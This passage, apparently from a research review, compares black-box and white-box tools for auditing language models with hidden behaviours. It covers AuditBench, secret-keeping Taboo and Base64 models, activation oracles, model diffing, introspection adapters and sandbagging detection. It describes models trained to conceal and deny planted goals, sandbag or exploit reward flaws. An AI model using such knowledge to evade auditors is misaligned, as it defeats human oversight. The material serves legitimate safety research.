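With the sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16. The tool ran the target on the 50 general questions, took the most active features at each token, and discarded those that a language model judged to be about grammar or to have no common theme. The remaining features included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until it noticed that the target objected to regulation of AI in particular.

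The features helped in the way an interpretability tool should, by pointing the agent to a subject it would not have thought of, although they did not reveal the behaviour itself. The agent did even better with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. An auditor with the scaffolded tools would have gained nothing here by examining the model's internals.

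The autoencoder's 8 of 16 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still appear in about one of every 130 comparisons. This group of targets alone allows 70 pairings of a behaviour with a white-box tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose this one as an illustration. They had also tuned the tools, including the filter that decides which features the agent sees, on six behaviours, one of which was anti-regulation. The activation oracles' 14 of 16 is far too large a gain to be chance, but the tuning applies to it too.

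Only a black-box tool, scaffolded user sampling, exposed the targets that favour Anthropic's employees. The agent rarely identified this behaviour with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent identified it 15 times out of 16 on the target trained on documents and 14 times out of 16 on the target trained on demonstrations. When these targets wrote messages as the user, they often introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies.

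### Extracting a single secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task, in which the target knows one specific fact, makes use of it and denies knowing it. They trained three types of target:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word without ever saying it.
- Side-constraint models obey an instruction that arrives in the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. They never reveal what it says.
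- User-gender models answer as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, but claim to know nothing about the user's gender.

The auditor here is a small language model that doesn't hold a conversation. It receives one question, the target's answer and the output of one tool, then gets one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. The baseline is the same auditor with only the question and answer.

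A sparse autoencoder can return hundreds of active features, so the researchers ranked them by

score = average activation × log(1 / *d*),

where *d* is the share of all text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all text scores 5 × 0.69 = 3.5. One with an average activation of 2 that is active on 1% of text scores 2 × 4.6 = 9.2, so it ranks higher even though it is weaker. This pushes down features that are active whatever the subject.

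The researchers also ran the white-box tools on the original model, which had no secret. The tools' output did not help the auditor identify the word or the gender, and sometimes misled it. This means the tools' benefit on the trained models came from the secret, not just from the extra text they gave the auditor. The control was less clean for the hidden instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

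On direct questions about the secret, prefilling and user sampling worked best, succeeding more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the gender. Almost nothing worked for the Taboo word, although prefilling improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language. The logit lens and the autoencoder generally beat the baseline but did worse than prefilling. One likely reason is that a target can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations that these tools read.

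In an earlier draft, the white-box tools looked far better on Taboo. The researchers had trained those targets without mixing in ordinary conversations, which left unnaturally strong signs of the secret in the activations. They then added ten times as many unrelated conversations and reported the weaker results. Even the revised task may exaggerate the need for special tools because, as Cywiński and colleagues point out, a person or a capable model could uncover some of these secrets just by talking to the target for longer.

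### Whether a tool reads the model or just makes it talk

Prefilling works because the target will reveal a secret if given the right input. A white-box tool can appear to succeed for the same reason, a problem *Pando* (2026) calls the elicitation confounder. If questions alone could have revealed the behaviour, a gain from the tool may come from better questioning rather than from information found only in the model's internals.

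To separate the two, *Pando* describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a target language model to follow a randomly chosen decision tree, such as one that approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and no past defaults. An agent sees the target's answers to ten questions, sometimes with the output of a white-box tool, and has to predict the target's decisions on new cases. The researchers also control whether the target explains its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all.

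When the explanations were faithful, an agent that used only the text did at least as well as one with any of the white-box tools. White-box access helped only when the tool's output isolated the features the decision depended on. In the loan example, a tool that highlighted income and defaults would be useful, but one that listed everything the model represents about the applicant probably would not.

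Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they audited their medical models with planted biases. How often a target stated its own bias correlated with how often a black-box audit found it (rank correlation 0.79). A benchmark will therefore favour black-box tools if its targets often state their biases, and give white-box tools more of a chance if they rarely do. Wang and colleagues also limited their agent to 15 turns and made each white-box reading use two of them, so the agent had to choose between reading the target's internals and asking it another question. This is closer to the choice a real auditor faces than a test where white-box readings use no turns.

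### Activation oracles

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens give the auditor a list of features or words to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer questions about activations directly. The oracle starts as a copy of the original model from which the target, the model being audited, was made. The researchers run the target on a prompt, record its activations, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a new prompt, next to a question such as "What is the secret word?"

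If the oracle's activation at a placeholder is *h* and the recorded one is *v*, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. This keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same length as *h*. For instance, if *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 2), then *h*′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Without the rescaling, an activation from a layer with very large values could swamp everything else in the oracle's prompt.

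The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had been following, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. All of the activations came from the original model, so the oracle was not trained on any fine-tuned target.

The oracle did better than every earlier white-box tool on the secrets from Cywiński and colleagues. It guessed the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best of those tools, and the hidden instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. It used a single question per secret, the better of two on validation data, whereas the earlier tools had needed separate tuning for each task. It matched or beat the best black-box tools on two of the three secrets. The exception was probably the hidden instruction, for which prefilling had exceeded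 90%.

An oracle can also seem to reveal what a model is thinking when it has only recovered the text the model was reading, a problem called text inversion. If the target's prompt mentions a beach and the oracle reports that the target is thinking about holidays, it may have recovered the word "beach" from the activations and guessed the rest, as any language model could have done from the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning models on invented people and giving the target only a name, so that the text contained no clue to the person's favourite food. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with it. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles were therefore recovering some information from the targets' training, though not reliably.

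Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the main problems with these oracles are invented details, vague answers and the difficulty of ruling out text inversion. They changed the training data, used more layers and added the activations more strongly, which raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. However, they describe the improved oracles as only marginally more capable, but substantially easier to use.

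Their tests also show how much the result of a comparison depends on the way the auditor uses the tool. On a task about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last activation. With the last 50 it scored 2.10, higher than the original model scored when asked the same question about the full text. For the Taboo word, the researchers asked the oracle ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Of every 1,000 single answers, about 466 were right and 534 wrong. The filter left about 194, of which 183 were right and 11 wrong. An auditor would lose more than half of the correct answers but would have very few false leads.

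Results with agents are less encouraging. In AuditBench, activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group of targets, making them one of the two best white-box tools. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that later work by Karvonen and colleagues found no clear gains from such tools for interpretability agents. Bauer and colleagues add that an auditor can often reach the same conclusion by reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer. They expect oracles to be most valuable when a model does much of its computation without writing it down.

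### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A developer who fine-tunes a model has both the old and new versions. Model diffing compares them so that the auditor can ignore what they share. One way is to run both on the same prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other.

Karvonen and colleagues gave these differences to their oracle. The targets were six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, with ordinary conversations mixed in. An agent read the oracle's answers and wrote a hypothesis about what the fine-tuning had done. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, which meant it had identified the subject of the training data. An earlier white-box method, which needed tuning for each task, did equally well, and both slightly outperformed black-box approaches. Higher scores required the agent to notice that the target was misaligned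 in general, but only one of the six models clearly was.

Another way is to subtract the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, describes a white-box method that breaks each matrix of weight differences into components and keeps only the strongest. The technique is singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix *D* as

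*D* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

with the strengths σ in decreasing order. If the strengths are 10, 2 and 1, the first component accounts for 100 of the total 105 when the strengths are squared, or about 95% of the change. Keeping only this component discards the small changes that fine-tuning makes everywhere and, if the planted behaviour lies mostly in the first component, leaves that behaviour in a purer form.

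On AuditBench, this gave substantial improvements over earlier methods for targets that had learned from documents, but hardly any for those that had learned from demonstrations. The same paper's black-box method did as well. It compares the probabilities that the target and a reference model give to each possible next word, and amplifies the differences. Suppose the target gives "Anthropic" a probability of 0.001 at some point in an answer and the reference gives it 0.00001. Ordinary sampling would produce the word about once in 1,000 tries, and many sampling settings would exclude it altogether. But the word is 100 times as likely in the target, so amplifying the difference makes it much more likely to appear. The reference doesn't have to be the original model, since the method also worked with a reference that had been instructed to behave safely.

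The white-box method therefore achieved the best results so far on some targets, but did not show that access to weights was necessary. *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (Kempf and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in its title. Sheshadri and colleagues used that paper's black-box method and a white-box method to find the invented facts and off-topic remarks in their retrained targets.

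### Training models to describe themselves

The best result on AuditBench so far may belong to a method that changes the target's weights and then asks it questions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of the same Llama model, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. To audit a new target built from the same model, the auditor attaches the adapter and asks the target what is unusual about its behaviour.

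With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or steers activations. But AuditBench's own results give 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the lead may be one point rather than six. The adapter needs access to the target's weights and a large collection of purpose-built models, so it takes a lot of resources to develop, but few to use on each new target.

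Its results on other games are mixed. One target was an openly available reconstruction of the model whose hidden objective three of the four human teams had found. The reconstruction had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in a reward signal. With the adapter, its answers revealed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. The adapter also helped with nine models that had been secretly trained to comply with harmful requests written in code. An automated summary of their answers, given five guesses, identified this behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models.

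The sandbagging models were harder. With the adapter attached, they described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench targets that do not sandbag. This is a real signal on models that had defeated ten earlier detection methods, but it is a weak one. Suppose that one in ten of the models an auditor examines is a sandbagger. If a model gives one answer that describes sandbagging, the chance that it really is one is

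(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

Asking many questions would sharpen the estimate, provided that the auditor knew how often comparable sound models give such answers.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false reports are common. When they attached the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it described came from the adapter's training examples rather than from the model. AuditBench barely penalises false reports, because every target has a planted behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without losing a point. An auditor who used the adapter on a sound model would have to investigate each plausible fault it listed.

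## Whether results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones

An organisation that audits its own model is looking for flaws that nobody planted. Ordinary training teaches a model thousands of things at once, and a natural flaw is usually a by-product of data that served another purpose. To plant a flaw, experimenters usually take a finished model and train it briefly on one subject. This concentrated training may leave marks that a natural flaw would not, which would make the tools look better than they are. But some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their target models to deny the planted behaviour, whereas nobody trains a pneumonia network to hide its use of hospital tags.

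Results on AuditBench varied with how the experimenters planted the behaviour. Two other studies looked at how much of a tool's success could come from the planting.

### The marks that narrow training leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted behaviours, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts and six on harmful advice. Six more were trained to keep a word secret, and one to prefer cats.

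The researchers ran each target and its original on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they took the activations *h* in the middle layer and averaged the difference over all the passages:

δ = average of (*h*<sub>target</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>).

If fine-tuning had changed the model only where the behaviour was relevant, δ would contain little information about that behaviour. Researchers tested this by translating δ into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word and records which words the model then predicts. Depending on the model and the type of behaviour, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning data. For one model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the first word was "Culinary".

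They also steered each target with δ while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the cat-preferring model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". The model had learned this preference from lists of numbers, so nobody could have guessed it by reading the training data.

GPT-5 agents then tried to work out the purpose of each target's fine-tuning. Some agents received the words and the steered answers, while others received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Agents could also send a limited number of prompts to both the target and the original. A grader scored each agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had roughly the right subject.

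| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more (% of targets) | Score of 4 or more (% of targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and steered answers | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Words and steered answers | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

This is a large improvement, but the agents without the tool could only chat. They lacked the prefilling and text-completion tools that did best on AuditBench, so the comparison does not show that an auditor needs access to the activations.

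The uplift also seems to depend on how narrow the fine-tuning was. Minder and colleagues applied the same method to the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, and found little or no readable trace. Adapting a model to a whole field left a weaker trace than the narrow fine-tuning used to plant flaws. For five of the planted false beliefs, they also compared two fine-tuned chat models with the raw models from before chat training. The difference then included both kinds of training, but the agent identified the planted subject about as well as before, so fine-tuning on documents about a single subject had left a clearer trace than all the chat training.

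The researchers suspected overfitting. Every training document concerned the same subject, so a model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time, whatever the text in front of it. They tested this by removing the change along δ and leaving everything else alone:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *P* *h*<sub>original</sub> + (*I* − *P*) *h*<sub>target</sub>,

where *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. For instance, if δ points along the first axis, the original's activation is (1, 2) and the target's is (4, 3), the new activation is (1, 3).

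In all three models tested, this made the target worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two of them it also made the target better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the change was overfitting. In the third, Gemma, replacing activations along any direction did some harm, so the result on ordinary text was unclear.

The researchers tried to weaken the trace by mixing unrelated web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. One unrelated passage for every ten documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a score above 2. The mixing also made the target models learn the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

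### The same quirk planted in different ways

If mixing weakens both the trace and the behaviour, a tool may fail on the mixed models because there is less to find. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by matching how often each version of a model showed its quirk. They planted each of three quirks in two small models, OLMo and Gemma, with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

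They trained models on three kinds of data: demonstrations, synthetic documents, and pairs of answers with one marked as better. (Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and is a common stage in making chat models.) They ran each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six methods. For the seventh, they reran the stage of OLMo's development that used 378,301 preference pairs, after altering or adding fewer than 2.5% of the pairs to favour the quirk. This integrated method comes closest to how a natural flaw might arise, because the model learns the quirk along with everything else at that stage.

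They also made 96 student models by distillation, each a clean model of the other type trained on the answers of a model that already had the quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues tested four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering with the average activation difference, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. All four compared the target model with its original. The table gives the average share of judgements in which the activation oracle's output led an investigator to the right quirk.

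| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1 |
| Integrated preference training only | 10.8 |
| Distilled from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Distilled from a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7 |
| Distilled from a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6 |

The oracle finds a quirk about two times in five in directly trained models. In students of preference-trained models, it finds the quirk about once in 18 attempts, although the students show their quirks about as often as their teachers. The researchers suggest that the original fine-tuning data may have an unnatural style, which students never see because they learn only from their teachers' ordinary-sounding answers.

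The logit lens scores varied even more. Each score is the total probability the lens gives to words related to the quirk, among its 100 likeliest words. In the last layer of OLMo, the submarine models' scores ranged from 0.034 after integrated training to 0.687 after training on demonstrations alone, a twentyfold difference. These two models mentioned submarines in 80.5% and 75.2% of their answers to military prompts, respectively, so the quirk was slightly weaker in the model that seemed much easier to read. In the layer before, the order reversed. The model trained on demonstrations alone scored 0.003, the lowest of the five, and the model with integrated training scored 0.012.

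No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest across quirks, tools and models, although integrated training usually ranked near the bottom for oracles and steering. Reordering the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the spread. But when the researchers replanted the submarine quirk using newly invented data instead of adapted real conversations, the models were generally harder to read.

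Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' findings. One possible reason is that mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in Minder and colleagues' models, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the quirk was equally strong. The two studies also used different models, data and tools, so the disagreement is unresolved. Benchmark designers cannot yet rely on mixing alone to make planted flaws realistic.

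Natural flaws raise a further difficulty because the tools relied heavily on comparison with the original model. The logit lens scored 0.687 with that comparison but about 0.00001 with only the target's activations. Sparse autoencoders, which Szablewski and colleagues also tried on Gemma, found a signal above the noise in only one of 12 models, even with the original for comparison. A company may keep earlier versions of its model, but a flaw that developed gradually during training has no clean "before" version.

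These experiments used very small models and harmless quirks, and integrated training covered only one late stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws that enter earlier to be even harder to detect, but have not tested this.

### Two natural flaws and how researchers confirmed them

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known natural flaw in an image classifier. The classifier was trained on a standard collection of photographs, and heat maps for its "horse" answers highlighted a source tag, a line of text at the bottom of the picture naming the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had one. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

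The heat maps led the researchers to suspect that the classifier relied on the tag, and they confirmed this by editing the pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it classified a photograph of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it. The edits matter because the tests with planted tags showed that a heat map can highlight a tag that a model ignores.

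No single edit could settle the second case. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to detect fractures in hip X-rays, which reached an AUC of 0.78. Some of the researchers had worked on the pneumonia networks that could recognise hospitals, so they already had reason to suspect shortcuts. The team also trained models to predict 19 other facts from the same X-rays, including the patient's age and sex, the scanner, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. All 19 models beat chance, and the scanner-type model had an AUC of 1.00. Fifteen of the 19 facts were also associated with fracture.

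This showed that the information was available, as the network that identified hospitals had shown in the pneumonia study. To see whether the fracture model depended on that information, Badgeley and colleagues tested it on X-rays chosen so that patients with and without fractures had similar profiles.

A simplified example shows how such matching works. Suppose that 80% of fracture X-rays and 30% of the others come from an emergency-room scanner, and that a model only recognises the scanner. If we pick one fracture X-ray and one other X-ray at random, only the fracture X-ray comes from the emergency room 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, and the two tie 38% of the time because both or neither come from there. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, which looks respectable. If the experimenter instead picks the X-rays without fractures so that 80% of them also come from the emergency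 room, this model's AUC drops to 0.50, while a model that could recognise a broken bone would keep its score.

The fracture model's AUC was 0.77 on a random test set and 0.76 after matching patients on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 after matching on all the patient variables, which included recent falls and pain. After matching on the hospital variables as well, it was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is indistinguishable from guessing.

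The experiment supports the conclusion that this model relied on hospital variables, but it doesn't show which ones. People often say the model relied on the scanner, which was the easiest fact to read from the image. However, the researchers matched the scanner only together with the other hospital variables, so the model could have relied mainly on the order's priority or on a combination. Badgeley and colleagues also tested another group's hip-fracture model in the same way, and it scored 0.99 with and without matching. Matching therefore doesn't reduce every model to chance, though that group's data had fewer variables to match on.

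The researchers made this discovery without an explanation tool, but they needed a list of suspect variables, records of each one for every patient, and enough X-rays to build balanced test sets. A model that passes their test could still make errors because of a variable that nobody recorded.

### Why misses go uncounted

Natural cases like these show that a flaw was real, but they can't give a tool's success rate, which is the share of existing flaws that the analyst finds. Experimenters who plant flaws know how many there are to find. In a natural model the total is unknown, so an analyst who confirms three flaws may have found all of them or three out of thirty.

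With natural flaws, an experimenter can still count how many of an analyst's reports are confirmed by a test, and compare groups of analysts by how many they confirm. But an unconfirmed report may still be correct, because some flaws are harder to test than others. An experimenter can quickly check whether a model relies on a tag in a photograph by removing the tag, but there may be no similarly quick way to show that a language model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Confirmed reports therefore over-represent flaws that allow clean experiments.

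A method ecologists use to count fish can, up to a point, estimate how many natural flaws a model has. Suppose one analyst confirms six flaws and a second, working independently, confirms five, with three in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's flaws, so if she finds about half of all flaws, there are about ten in total. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both analysts use heat maps, and the model has four more flaws involving a blur that heat maps don't reveal, both will miss them and the estimate will still be ten.

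### Scoring explanations of behaviour that nobody planted

One way to test a tool without knowing how many natural flaws a model has is to start from behaviour somebody has already noticed and see whether the tool helps to explain it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which checks each explanation by changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

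In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function with misleading parameter names, "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

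CHIVE produces such cases in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from the target to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to isolate the cause. After each edit, the target answers 30 more times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
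4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline drops the weakly supported ones.

The researchers score only the effects of the edits, not the explanations themselves, since many of the explanations are probably incomplete. Each test item claims that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims with changes in between, because 30 responses give only a rough measurement. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 30 points could easily reflect a true change of 15 or 45.

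The false claims come from edits that the investigator thought worth trying, so they are plausible. Further filters remove edits that changed several things at once and effects that did not recur on a second attempt. For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained from 1,408 investigations.

A second AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call a white-box tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (models trained to describe an activation in free text). The table gives the AUC for Opus and two agents from other companies.

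| What the agent had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two significantly harmed Gemini's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, rewrote the prompts, and had another model spend a night trying to optimise each tool's set-up. The tools still didn't help, and they didn't help on a second target either.

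The agents did use their tools. When Opus had a tool, it changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, usually towards "this edit will make no difference". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one failure, the autoencoder misled the agent using it. Gemma, asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool listed in its prompt. The agent given only the conversation noticed the copying. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, one of whom is xQc, so the agent with the autoencoder concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity's name and that changing the default would have no effect.

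Karvonen and colleagues think natural behaviour differs from planted flaws in what the tool has to reveal. With a model that hides a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part of the prompt matters. The tools tended to show both the cause and the behaviour without linking them. Among the true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two in only 3 of 479 cases.

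Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to suggest causes, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, which had finished training before the cases appeared, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are suggestive at most, and the test does not cover tools that scan thousands of conversations for something odd.

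Predicting the result of an edit has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can question the target can run the edit and see. The task stands in for cases where no such check exists, and the tools might do better or worse there. The agents in this experiment could only read activations, because steering the model would have come close to running the edit. Nobody knows the highest score possible without running it. The pipeline also leaves out rare behaviour and can't count what the investigator overlooked while reading the responses. The experiment is good evidence that tools which succeed on planted secrets may add nothing when an analyst wants to explain ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well they detect hidden objectives.

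### When one model in twenty is flawed

Planted and natural flaws also differ in how common they are. Every target in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, but an organisation checking its models before release would hope that most have no serious hidden behaviour.

Suppose a tool flags 80% of flawed models and also 20% of sound ones. A benchmark made up only of flawed models would measure the 80% detection rate but not the false alarms. If an auditor used the tool on 1,000 models, 50 of them flawed, it would flag 40 of the flawed models and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged models, or about 17%, would be flawed.

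A more cautious tool might flag only 50% of flawed models but also only 2% of sound ones.

| | Flawed models flagged (of 50) | Sound models flagged (of 950) | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Cautious tool | 25 | 19 | 57% |

The benchmark would rank the first tool well ahead, at 80% against 50%. In practice, the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. The cautious tool misses 25 flawed models and the first tool misses 10, but an auditor who uses the first tool has to investigate 190 sound models. If she doesn't have time for that, she may start to ignore its alarms.

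For at least half of the first tool's alarms to be correct, it could flag at most 40 of the 950 sound models, or about 4.2%. Showing that a tool is this reliable takes many sound models. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 4.2% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 70 sound models, so a benchmark with ten would be too small. Adebayo and colleagues included normal models in their heat-map tests and found that false alarms were a serious problem.

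The example treats a model as either flawed or sound, but a real model without the flaw in question probably has others. Some of the 190 alarms might therefore be useful discoveries, but an auditor would have to follow them up to find out.

A second, independent test can make a tool with many false alarms useful. Suppose the auditor follows up all 230 alarms with an experiment that confirms 90% of real flaws and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. About 36 real flaws and nine or ten false ones would pass, so nearly four in five of the confirmed reports would be correct. The follow-up is cheap when changing the prompt is enough to test for the flaw. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about $1.90 in model fees, so 230 would cost roughly $440. For a suspected hidden objective, the auditor may have no such experiment, and how far she can trust the tool then depends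 on its own false-alarm rate.

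## Whether proxy scores predict success on the task

Tests with analysts take a lot of resources even when the analysts are AI agents. The main AuditBench experiment took 11,648 audits. Developers therefore usually use a proxy metric that needs no analyst to choose between methods or between versions of one method. This only works if the methods that score well are also the ones that help analysts most.

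### Comparing two rankings

To check a proxy, a researcher scores several methods with it, has analysts do the task with each method, and measures how well the two rankings agree. One common measure is Kendall's τ. For every pair of methods, the researcher asks whether the proxy and the task put the same method ahead. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs).

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1.

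Suppose a network relies on a hospital tag, and five heat-map methods produce these results:

| Method | Overlap of heat map with tag (%) | Analysts who name the tag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 25 |
| E | 50 | 20 |

The two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs of methods and disagree about A and B and about A and C, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Despite this positive correlation, a developer who picks the method with the highest overlap gets a success rate of 30%, while another method reaches 45%.

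Five methods are also too few to establish much. Of their 120 possible orders, 14 would give a τ of 0.6 or more, so an unrelated proxy would do this well about 12% of the time. The task scores are noisy too. With 30 analysts per method, the difference between 45% and 30% has a standard error of about 12 points, so A might really be as good as B. This noise tends to pull τ towards zero, so a low τ can mean either that the proxy is bad or that the study had too few analysts.

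Even a τ of 1 would not show that any method is useful, because τ only compares the methods with one another. If 38% of analysts found the tag without a heat map, only B and C would help.

### Heat-map scores and people's decisions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared standard heat-map scores with the performance of 320 lay people. Each person saw photographs with the label that an ImageNet network had given them and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some people had nothing else to go on. Others also had one of four aids:

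- a heat map from GradCAM, which uses the gradients and activations of the network's last convolutional layer
- a heat map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that makes the network most confident in its label
- a heat map from a salient-object detector, which highlights the main object in a picture and ignores the network altogether
- three nearest neighbours, the training photographs with the predicted label that the network represents most similarly.

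The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had subtly altered the remaining third to make the network fail.

| Aid | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

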